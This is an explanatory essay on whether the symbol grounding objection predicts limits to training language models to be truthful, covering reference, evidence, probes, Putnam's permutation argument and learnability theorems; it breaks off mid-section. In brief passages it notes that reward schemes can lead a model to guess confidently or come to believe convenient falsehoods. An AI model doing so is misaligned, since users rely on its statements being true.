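# What the symbol grounding objection predicts about training AI to be truthful

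## What is the symbol grounding objection, and what does truthfulness training do?

The symbol grounding objection is a philosophical argument about computer systems that learn from text alone. Such a system can connect words only to other words. The argument holds that it therefore lacks symbol grounding, which is a connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for, made by something other than more symbols. The argument is older than today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but it bears on their developers' goal of getting them to state truths, because whether a statement is true depends on how the world is.

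### The dictionary and the octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. He was criticizing the theory, long dominant in cognitive science, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, never to what any of them means. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language, and he adds in a footnote that even having all of Chinese literature would not help.

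Harnad's own solution is to ground a basic stock of words in the senses. People learn to pick out horses and stripes by seeing them, and that ability grounds the words "horse" and "stripes". Other words can then be grounded through description. Someone who has never seen a zebra, but knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise one at first sight. In Harnad's view, text can ground many new words this way, but it cannot ground the basic stock. He also wrote that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If a machine such as an automated dictionary performs well enough, its symbols don't need meanings of their own. More than thirty years later, in exchanges with ChatGPT that appear in *Language Writ Large* (2024), he told the system that it lacks grounding "just as a dictionary does".

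In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models. They describe two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable, though it knows no English and cannot see either island. It studies the messages until it can predict with great accuracy how one speaker will reply to the other, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then the remaining speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that used to follow similar messages. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon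 out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

The story supports two claims, one about meaning and one about performance. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. They argue that no learner can recover that relation from forms alone, because forms carry too little information. They also predict that its replies will eventually expose the octopus. When they tried the bear emergency in 2019 on GPT-2, an early language model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction has held up poorly. By 2023, language models often answered the catapult question plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch, and the intuition that the octopus's messages mean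 nothing remained. Opinion is still "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Sensory experience, reference and evidence

Much of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which Coelho Mollo and Millière say is used in five ways. Sensory grounding, the kind Harnad proposed, connects a word to perceptions and movements. For example, it connects "football" to the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one inner representation to another, and doesn't explain what connects either of them to the world.

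Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the particular thing it is about. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and a map of Paris arguably does too. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can have reference without any senses, through the causal history that links its internal states to the world. They think the case is strongest for models further trained on human feedback. By contrast, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that humans supply whatever grounding a language model has.

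Access to evidence is a separate property. A system has it when different facts would tend to cause different outputs. The closest of the five uses is what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, a link from words to a store of information. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that suggested diagnoses for blood infections by searching a base of medical rules. A store of information can be wrong, so a link to one gives access to evidence only to the extent that its entries depend on the facts.

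A system can refer to something without having evidence about it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even if the name in those answers did refer to Kalai, that would not make the dates more accurate. Conversely, a calibrated scale gives reliably correct readings, although few people would say the scale itself refers to anything, because its users interpret the readings. Reference may even be unsettled while truth is settled, if one accepts Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, which reassigns what all the words refer to without changing any sentence's truth value.

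Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, draws the same distinction using a laboratory result. A calibrated assay can produce the sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", and a text-only model can produce it because such numbers fit the genre. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the assay has checks that could expose an error. Reynolds concludes that showing a system's words have content does not show that the system can detect and repair a new mistake.

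The objection therefore contains two complaints. The first is that a model's words refer to nothing. The second is that a model lacks the evidence to tell the actual world from a coherent alternative. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. The second complaint looks like the more serious problem for the truth of a model's statements.

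### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is correct. A traveller who read last year's timetable, thinking it was current, might tell a stranger that the train leaves at 9:15 when it now leaves at 9:40. The traveller would be honest, but the statement would be false. A model that learned from last year's timetable could make the same honest mistake.

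Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the definitions into logic and added a term for having true beliefs, "undeluded". In their strictest form, for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

Chain the last two together and truthfulness follows. Honesty alone does not give it. Training that makes a system perfectly honest yields true statements only so far as the system's beliefs are already true, and beliefs are exactly where the complaint about missing evidence applies. Evans and colleagues saw a further danger. If training rewards a system for honesty and also for some convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They preferred truthfulness as the standard partly for this reason,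 and partly because it is hard to establish what a machine believes. (They suggest ascribing those beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to its computations.)

Perfect truthfulness is too much to demand, so "Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that a system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends partly on the information the system had.

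Some philosophers find this notion of honesty too thin. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow the case of Mary, whose boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. They propose defining honest acts by the reasons those acts give others for trust. That fairly describes what people want from an honest partner, but the thin definition is more useful here because the grounding objection concerns whether statement, belief and fact match at all.

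### How a model learns

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors for the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of words or more. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false, so the network becomes more likely to reproduce a confident error on a web page, just as it does a correct sentence.

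Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model would still generate some errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid strings and random plausible errors. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, both small when the model is well calibrated and plausible errors far outnumber valid strings.) Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to invent dates for at least a fifth of them. These errors come from a lack of evidence, which would remain whatever the model's words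 refer to.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage, post-training, makes it useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the subject, gives the usual order. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Next they show it pairs of its own answers, with the one people preferred marked in each pair. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to high rewards.

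A training stage counts as truthfulness training only when its signal is meant to favour true statements. Such a signal can come from four places.

- Human ratings. People judge which answers are accurate, and developers often train a second network to predict those judgements so that it can score far more answers than people could read.
- Checked answers. A program compares the model's answer with a reference answer, or runs a test on it. The scoring rule matters here. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with any chance of being right beats an admission of ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues point out. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards of this kind teach a model to make claims it cannot support, so far only in small models.
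- Consistency. The signal measures how well a model's answers fit together, with no outside check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a close relative of this: it scores each model's answers by how they relate to other models' answers, then trains on the contrast between the highest and lowest scorers. Its theorem says that models do best by reporting their beliefs as they are, which is a guarantee of honesty and leaves open whether the beliefs are true.
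- Tools and outcomes. The model searches a record, runs the code it has written, or takes an action, and the result feeds back into what it does next. Reynolds contrasts a model that reads a failed test and revises its program with one that writes the program once and stops.

Bender and Koller would count some of this as more than text alone. Their argument is about training on string prediction, and they exempt datasets in which people have labelled how one text relates to another. They also grant that the unit tests in published code, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, could give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them. So even someone who accepts their argument could dispute how much of post-training it covers.

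### Activations and probes

A model's statements are poor evidence of its beliefs because training shapes the statements directly. Researchers therefore also study the model's activations, the vectors that each layer computes for every token as the network processes a text. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers label statements as true or false, run each through the model, and record the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer. They then look for a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h + b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones, and test the result on statements they held back. This kind of probe is called linear because it only weights and adds the activations.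 The vector *w* defines a direction in activation space, called a truth direction.

Researchers used probes before the current debate. Bender and Koller cite several that found grammatical information, such as subject-verb agreement, in the models of their day, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which activations carried signals about factual accuracy. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A probe also detects whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be truth.

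### The objection to truthfulness training

According to the symbol grounding objection, a language model can never compare the text it is trained on with the world. It starts from text that people wrote, some of it true and some of it false. Developers then correct it, but a rater's verdict reaches the model as a score on a piece of text, a reference answer usually comes from another text, a consistency check compares the model's text with more of its own text, and even a search engine or a test program returns a string of characters. If every signal is more text, what makes the training aim at truth rather than at whatever people have written down?

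## Does the objection predict anything that could be observed?

One version of the objection is that text does not settle what the facts are. Experiments can test this version because it makes predictions, some of which could turn out to be false. Another version is that a model's words refer to nothing, which by itself predicts nothing about how the model will behave.

### The permutation argument

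The philosopher Hilary Putnam stated the complaint about reference most exactly. Suppose the world contains only a cat, a dog and a cherry, and people call them Tom, Rex and Ruby. The cat is asleep, the cherry is red, and the dog is watching the cat. Now suppose every name shifts by one, so that "Tom" names the dog, "Rex" the cherry and "Ruby" the cat. The predicates, the words for properties and relations, shift in the same way, so that whatever applied to the cat now applies to the dog, and so on.

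| Expression | Usual assignment | New assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the cherry |
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the cat |
| "is asleep" | applies to the cat | applies to the dog |
| "is red" | applies to the cherry | applies to the cat |
| "watches" | holds from dog to cat | holds from cherry to dog |

"Tom is asleep" was true because "Tom" named the cat and "is asleep" applied to the cat. Under the new assignment it is still true, because "Tom" now names the dog and "is asleep" applies to the dog. The dog may be awake, since "is asleep" no longer means being asleep. "Rex watches Tom" also stays true, and "Ruby is asleep" stays false.

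The same holds for every sentence in the language. If π is the shift, so that π(cat) is the dog, then a name that stood for an object *o* now stands for π(*o*), and a predicate now applies to π(*o*) exactly when it used to apply to *o*. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and so do sentences built from them with "and", "or" and "not", because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. "Something is asleep" also keeps its truth value, because it depends only on whether the predicate applies to at least one object, and the shift never merges two objects or drops one.

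Putnam extended the result from the actual world to all possible ones. He reinterpreted "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to refer to trees in any world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, and chose suitable assignments for the remaining worlds. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same possible worlds as before, so no discovery about the world could show which assignment is right.

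Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that writes English*, a language with English syntax but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model trained on it would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. When the new meanings come from a permutation, the point extends to truthfulness training, because a rater who marks true sentences as true, or a program that checks answers, gives the same marks under either set of meanings. The permutation argument alone therefore predicts no difference in behaviour before or after truthfulness training.

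The permutation argument also applies to human words as much as to a model's. One could reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word, but Putnam answered that a permutation can also change what "cause" refers to. David Lewis objected, in *Putnam's Paradox*, that the causal connection itself fixes reference, not a sentence about it. Much of the debate about language models is about whether they have such a connection.

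### Do a model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's history may be enough for it to refer. They describe two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it after reading it in a one-sentence article, which is all he has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Unlike the ants, who have claimed nothing, Luke has made a claim about Peano, although it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

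Luke's beliefs can't connect the name to Peano, since his only substantive belief about Peano is wrong and describes Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the name refers to Peano because of its history, which runs from the article back through earlier speakers to Peano himself. A model trained on the same article receives the name with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the way this account requires. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), think that models' text can have meaning because it derives from human text, even if the models don't belong to that community. They think this is true even of n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences.

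Two replies from 2025 argue that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. Gary Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that the history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen as well as H2O, since every sample of water contains oxygen. History alone can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. He adds that the philosopher Saul Kripke, on whose work Mandelkern and Linzen draw, required each new speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would stop models' words from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't need them, but he doubts that either is true.

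Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue from intentions. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing that could determine this, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases. The vector is the same at the input, but the vectors in later layers differ. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense once the network has processed the context. A vector that tracks a word's sense may still fall short of an intention, so this evidence does not settle the dispute.

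A different argument for reference doesn't depend on speakers' intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. The selection condition allows for error, because a state that was selected to track something can fail to track it.

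Text-only models can meet the information condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text live in the world. Training that rewards accurate answers can meet the selection condition, because accuracy depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction is sometimes enough to meet it. For example, a model that predicts moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board.

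The step from reward to accuracy is weak because if raters reward the answers they believe, training selects states that track the raters' beliefs. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) similarly objects that evolution shaped a frog's fly detector through the flies that the frog caught or missed, whereas human raters shape a model through their reactions to its language. On this view, any connection to the world belongs to the raters. Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently strong command of language. If so, behavioural evidence could not test this version of the objection.

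About half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Experiments could address parts of this dispute. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that Putnam's conditions for belonging to a linguistic community include intentions about meaning, and that researchers could test whether models meet these conditions.

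We could infer little about accuracy from either outcome. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that models may refer successfully and still produce falsehoods. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models' outputs mean nothing, but accept that people gain knowledge from them.

A thought experiment shows how the two complaints differ. An English reader has a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody has deciphered, and a short text in both Linear A and English. The reader can learn almost nothing from the encyclopaedia alone, but a great deal with the short text as a key, even though the key itself contains very little information. Patterns in the encyclopaedia can also help with the translation. For example, one word might mean either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and another seems to mean "fur". If the encyclopaedia shows that the second thing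 is nearly always present when the first is, "rabbit" becomes the better guess. But even a perfect key would not correct the encyclopaedia's mistakes, such as the wrong year for a volcanic eruption.

### Two worlds with the same text

The complaint about evidence starts from mistakes of that kind. Suppose a volcano erupted in 1612 and the only witness wrote "1612" in a ship's log. In another possible world, it erupted in 1613 and the witness got the year wrong, but everything anyone ever wrote is exactly the same. A learner that has only the text receives identical input in both worlds, so it ends up in the same state and gives the same answer, which is false in one of them.

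More generally, let C(*w*) be the corpus, the whole body of training text, that a world *w* would produce, and let L be any procedure that turns a corpus into a model. If C(*w*₁) = C(*w*₂), then L(C(*w*₁)) = L(C(*w*₂)). (If L involves chance, the possible results have the same probabilities in both worlds.) The size of the network and the amount of computation make no difference. For a learner that reasons in probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two worlds after it has read a corpus *c*:

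P(*w*₁ | *c*) / P(*w*₂ | *c*) = [P(*c* | *w*₁) / P(*c* | *w*₂)] × [P(*w*₁) / P(*w*₂)]

The text can change the odds only through the first bracket, which equals 1 when both worlds would produce the same text, so the learner keeps the odds it started with. Those odds may be good, because witnesses usually know what year it is, and a learner that assumes so will often be right. The argument shows only that nothing in the text could correct the learner when that assumption is wrong.

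The two-world argument does not involve reference. It also applies only to worlds that would have produced the same text, and most imaginable changes to the world would have changed the text. If Paris were not the capital of France, for example, millions of documents would read differently. Several impossibility theorems make versions of the argument precise, but how many facts it covers in practice is an empirical question.

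A rival view holds that the two-world argument applies to almost no cases that matter. Facts have consequences, so a falsehood needs other falsehoods to support it, and the people who wrote them will have missed something, such as a date that doesn't fit or a letter that should exist but doesn't. A stronger model works out more of the consequences and so finds more of these traces. Training on prediction may also encourage models to find them, since a model will predict text better if it can work out why people wrote it, including when they were mistaken or lying. The rival view is compatible with the argument's logic but denies that different worlds with the same text are common enough to worry about. Experiments can measure how well models find the traces.

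### Is a person who has only read about a subject better off?

People depend on testimony too. A historian who knows a medieval siege only from chronicles couldn't distinguish it from a different siege that would have left the same chronicles. If the two-world argument showed that models can't know what is true, it would seem to show the same about historians.

This reply is logically correct. The argument holds for any learner, and the same texts on a single subject leave the same facts open for a person and a model. But the person can also draw on direct experience of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves make the comparison with human testimony, and they call models' complete dependence on it a substantial difference. The historian has spent a lifetime comparing reports with facts. She has been caught in rain that forecasts missed, and she has heard colleagues describe meetings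 she attended. This has taught her something about how witnesses go wrong, which she can apply to the chroniclers. She can also dig at the site. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* represents this extra resource as an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to the world and has no counterpart for models.

A text-only model has a partial substitute for checking sources against the world. Its training text includes retractions, court judgments and scholars' criticisms of earlier scholars, so it can learn which kinds of source other people have found unreliable. But those reports are also testimony, so they won't correct an error that all the checkers share.

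The closest human case is Izzy, whom Mandelkern and Linzen imagine living in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends his messages. They use him to argue that a speaker cut off from the world can still refer to things in it. Izzy's "Peano" may refer to Peano, but he can check what one person tells him about Peano only by asking another. He still has an advantage over a model in pretraining, because he can choose what to ask and see what happens. If he writes "Get me out of here!" and someone opens the chamber, he learns something he could not have learned from reading alone. Reynolds bases an account of how systems correct their errors on a similar contrast.

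The comparison with testimony therefore refutes the claim that nobody can learn the truth from text. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a learner with fewer ways to check what it reads will be unable to settle more facts, and the predictions about truthfulness depend only on that weaker claim.

### Six predictions

Prediction 1 comes from the strong form of the objection, that text carries too little information about the world. Predictions 2 to 6 come from the two-world argument, combined with ordinary assumptions about how training works. Prediction 1 could fail while the other five held. Even if all five held, that would not show that a model's words lack reference.

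1. World structure. A model trained only on text will not recover the structure of the world, such as where cities lie in relation to one another. Bender and Koller's claim about form points this way, but the two-world argument doesn't. The positions of cities affect what people write about journeys, borders and time zones, so a map could well be recoverable from text. The prediction fails if a probe reads the locations of cities off a text-only model's activations, including cities that the researchers left out when they trained the probe. The result would be stronger still if changing those activations changed the model's answers to match.

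2. Corpus tracking. A model's internal truth signal, if it has one, will follow what the corpus says consistently. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting text, so where nearly all the text agrees on a falsehood, treating it as true costs nothing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* has a formal counterpart. It calls an output sound if it is among the conclusions that an idealised person could draw from human-written content. A sound output can be false, but only when the falsehood was already among those conclusions. The prediction fails if a probe trained on uncontroversial statements regularly marks as false the errors that the corpus repeats without correction. Famous misconceptions make a poor test, because a large corpus usually contains the debunking as well.

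3. Coherent falsehoods. A model can detect a falsehood from the inside in proportion to how much it clashes with the rest of what the model knows, and can't detect one that clashes with nothing. Let S be a false statement and K everything else the model has learned. The evidence against S is the ratio P(K | not S) / P(K | S). The ratio is enormous for the claim that water boils at 40 degrees at sea level, which conflicts with cooking, medicine and steam engines. It is close to 1 for a wrong birthplace of a minor poet. Here the rival view disagrees most directly, because it expects stronger models to find traces that weaker ones missed. The prediction fails if models reliably pick out falsehoods that fit everything else they know. Researchers would need to rule out that the model has merely noticed something odd about how it learned the claim, such as many documents in one style, since a true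 claim taught the same way would look just as odd.

4. Consistency training. Training a model to be consistent, with no outside check, will find the most prominent coherent way of labelling statements true or false, whether or not it is the correct one. Suppose the only rule is that a statement and its negation get opposite labels. With 100 such pairs, 2¹⁰⁰ labellings obey the rule, and just one of them is right throughout. Further rules of logic eliminate most of the others, but they can't eliminate the beliefs of a community that is wrong without contradicting itself. What decides between the survivors is whichever labelling the model already represents most strongly. The prediction fails if consistency training settles on the truth even when researchers have made a false but coherent labelling more prominent.

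5. Human labels. Labels from people can't separate what is true from what the labellers believe. Where the labellers are right, "state what is true" and "state what the labellers believe" earn the same reward. Where they are wrong, only the rule about belief earns it. No label ever favours truth over belief, and careful labellers merely make the cases of conflict rarer. A model could still learn the rule about truth, for instance if it finds that rule simpler and the labels contain few mistakes. The prediction therefore fails if models trained on labels with systematic errors regularly give the right answer where the labellers were wrong. Correcting random slips would count for little, because those don't reflect what the labellers believe.

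6. Added channels. A new channel to the world, such as images, measurements or the results of actions, will make a model more truthful only about the facts it bears on. A second channel helps with two worlds that produce the same text if they would produce different readings on that channel. A photograph can show whether a bridge has three arches or four, but not what year a parliament passed a law. The prediction fails if training on images makes a model much more accurate about legal history, or if a channel that does bear on a fact brings no improvement there. It needs one safeguard. A channel can also help indirectly, by revealing which written sources are reliable, and someone determined to save the prediction could stretch "bears on" to cover any improvement at all. Researchers should decide which facts a channel bears on before they run the test.

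## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

The theorems prove that some learners cannot work out which world they are in, however capable they are and however much they read. They don't prove that a model can't be truthful. A small change to the evidence the learner receives, or to what counts as success, can make an impossible task easy.

### Learning which expressions are equal

In a unit test, a line such as "assert x == 3" shows that two expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller had allowed that such tests could give partial grounding. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could get from an unlimited number of these lines.

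In the proof, an imaginary device called an assertion oracle replaces the corpus. The learner picks two expressions and a context, which is the text before and after them. The oracle returns 1 if the expressions have the same value in that context and 0 if they don't. It can give the learner more information than a corpus, which contains only the assertions that programmers chose to write.

The learner must emulate the language using two machines. The first can query the oracle and turns each expression into a representation, such as a number. The second receives two representations and a context, but cannot query the oracle, and must always decide correctly whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The same two machines must work for every language in a given class, because the learner has no advance information about which one it must emulate.

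Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, because "2+6" is always 8. A language with variables is not, because "x+6" is 8 after "x = 2" and 9 after "x = 3".

Their first theorem is that a learner can emulate all strongly transparent languages. The proof lists every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent an expression, the first machine goes down the list, uses the oracle to check whether each string equals the expression, and outputs the position of the first one that does. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. "2+2" and "1+3" both lead to the position of "4", while "5" leads to a different position. The second machine only checks whether two positions match, and transparency guarantees that the answer holds in every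 context.

This learner never finds out what number "4" stands for. The oracle reveals only whether values match, so its answers would stay the same under any permutation of the values, as in Putnam's argument. If the only values are true and false, the learner can sort sentences into two groups, but matching alone doesn't show which group is true. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a learner that sees only pairs of items with opposite labels and isn't told which item has which label. If a labelling and its exact reverse are both candidates, this learner can't tell them apart.

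### The hidden number

The second theorem of Merrill and colleagues is about languages that are not transparent. They define a class of programming languages that differ only in the fixed value of one symbol, M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Every program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether some number *n* is less than M. The program then prints either leq() or True. *n* varies from program to program, and leq() has the same value as True exactly when *n* is less than M.

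Suppose some pair of machines could emulate every language in this class.

1. Let M be infinity. The first machine has to stop at some point, so it represents leq() and True after finitely many questions. Let N be the largest *n* in any program it asked about. In all of those programs, leq() and True were equal, because every whole number is less than infinity.
2. Now let M be N + 1. Every *n* up to N is still less than M, so the oracle gives the same answers as before. The first machine therefore goes through the same steps and produces the same representations.
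3. Give the second machine these representations and the program in which *n* is N + 1. Its input is the same for both languages, so its verdict is too. But N + 1 is less than infinity and not less than N + 1. In the first language leq() equals True, and in the second it doesn't, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

More questions would not help, because a larger N only calls for a larger hidden number.

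The learner lacks a fact, the value of M, though Merrill and colleagues present this as a limit on acquiring meaning. Anyone who knows Python and that value can run all of these programs, and the paper compares M to a cryptographic key. The theorem therefore supports the complaint about evidence more than the one about reference. It also requires *n* to be unlimited. If *n* never exceeded a million, the learner could find out all it needed about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time.

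An appendix to the paper considers a case closer to a real corpus, which pools many authors with different beliefs. Suppose the oracle calls two sentences equal whenever at least one author would. Ann thinks sentences A and B are both false. Bob may agree with her, or he may think A is false and B is true. The oracle calls the sentences equal in either case, because Ann does, so even infinitely many questions couldn't reveal whether anyone believes B. However, this oracle discards more information than a real corpus does, since real text often shows who made a claim and how many others made it.

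### Transparency in trained models

The first theorem shows that a suitable learner exists, but not that ordinary training produces one. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained small models from scratch on statements that two logical formulas have the same value, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F). They then trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether two new formulas were equal. The probe was right 98.8% of the time on a model trained to predict the next token, and about 50% of the time on a network with random weights. When they changed the language so that a formula's value could depend on its surroundings, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

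The hidden-number theorem does not explain this drop. It requires an infinite class of languages, but there was only one altered language, which some learner could in principle emulate. Context made the task harder for the model, but not impossible.

The probe did no better than chance unless the training text included statements that a formula equals itself. However, a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing. For a second model, which learned by filling in hidden tokens, the simpler probe was at chance even in the transparent language, but the model was right about 95% of the time when Wu and colleagues tested it directly on the values of single formulas.

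### Identification in the limit

In a much older line of theory, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner reads strings instead of consulting an oracle. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this as a game. The learner has a list of candidate languages, each a set of strings, and one of them is the target. An adversary presents the target's strings one by one, in any order and with any number of repeats, but it must present every string eventually. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target. It identifies the target in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point.

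The game applies to truth if the strings are statements and each candidate is a possible world, represented by the set of statements that are true in it. The corpus then contains only true statements and eventually contains all of them.

Suppose the only statements are "the lighthouse lamp was lit on night 1", "the lighthouse lamp was lit on night 2", and so on. In one possible world the lamp was lit only on night 1, in another only on nights 1 and 2, and so on for every number of nights. In one further world, it was lit every night. If we represent each world by the set of nights on which the lamp was lit, the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all natural numbers.

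No learner can identify the target in all of these worlds. The adversary first repeats "1" until the learner guesses {1}. A successful learner must eventually guess {1}, because the text might repeat "1" forever, in which case {1} would be the target. The adversary then repeats "2" until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then "3" until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, it fails in that finite world. If it always makes the expected guess, the text will include every number, so the lamp was lit every night. But the learner has guessed a finite world infinitely often, so it fails in this case too.

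The task would be easy without the world in which the lamp is always lit, because the learner could guess the highest number seen so far. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition that separates the two cases, and Li and colleagues restate it. Every candidate must have a telltale, a finite set of its own strings that are not all in any smaller candidate inside it. For {1, 2, 3} the single number 3 is a telltale, because the smaller sets lack it. The set of all natural numbers has no telltale, because any finite set of numbers has a highest member *m* and is therefore contained in the smaller candidate {1, …, *m*}.

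Many collections fail this condition. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives the example of the set of all integers together with the sets that lack exactly one integer. If each set represents a possible world, every item on an endless list is true in one world, and exactly one item is false in each of the others. At any moment the learner has read only finitely many items, so a false one could be among those it hasn't read.

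The two-world argument was about worlds that produce exactly the same text. Here the complete texts differ, but the learner never has a complete text. If it has read nothing about night 42, either the lamp was dark or the report hasn't arrived yet.

It also differs from the hidden-number theorem, although M resembles the number of nights on which the lamp was lit. The assertion oracle gives negative answers, so a learner that could keep revising its guess would solve the hidden-number problem by assuming that M is infinity until the oracle returned a 0, and then narrowing M down. Merrill and colleagues' learner fails because it has to stop, whereas Gold's fails because it never receives a negative answer.

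### Detecting a model's false statements

Spotting errors might seem easier than identifying the whole world. A detector for this task reads the same corpus of true statements, can look up what a given model would state, and must determine in the limit whether the model states any falsehoods.

Suppose the model states that the lamp was lit every night. The adversary can again repeat "1" until the detector flags the model, then "2" until the detector flags it again, and so on. If the detector ever stops flagging the model, the detector fails in that finite world. If the detector never stops, the lamp was lit every night, so the model was right and the detector flagged it infinitely often.

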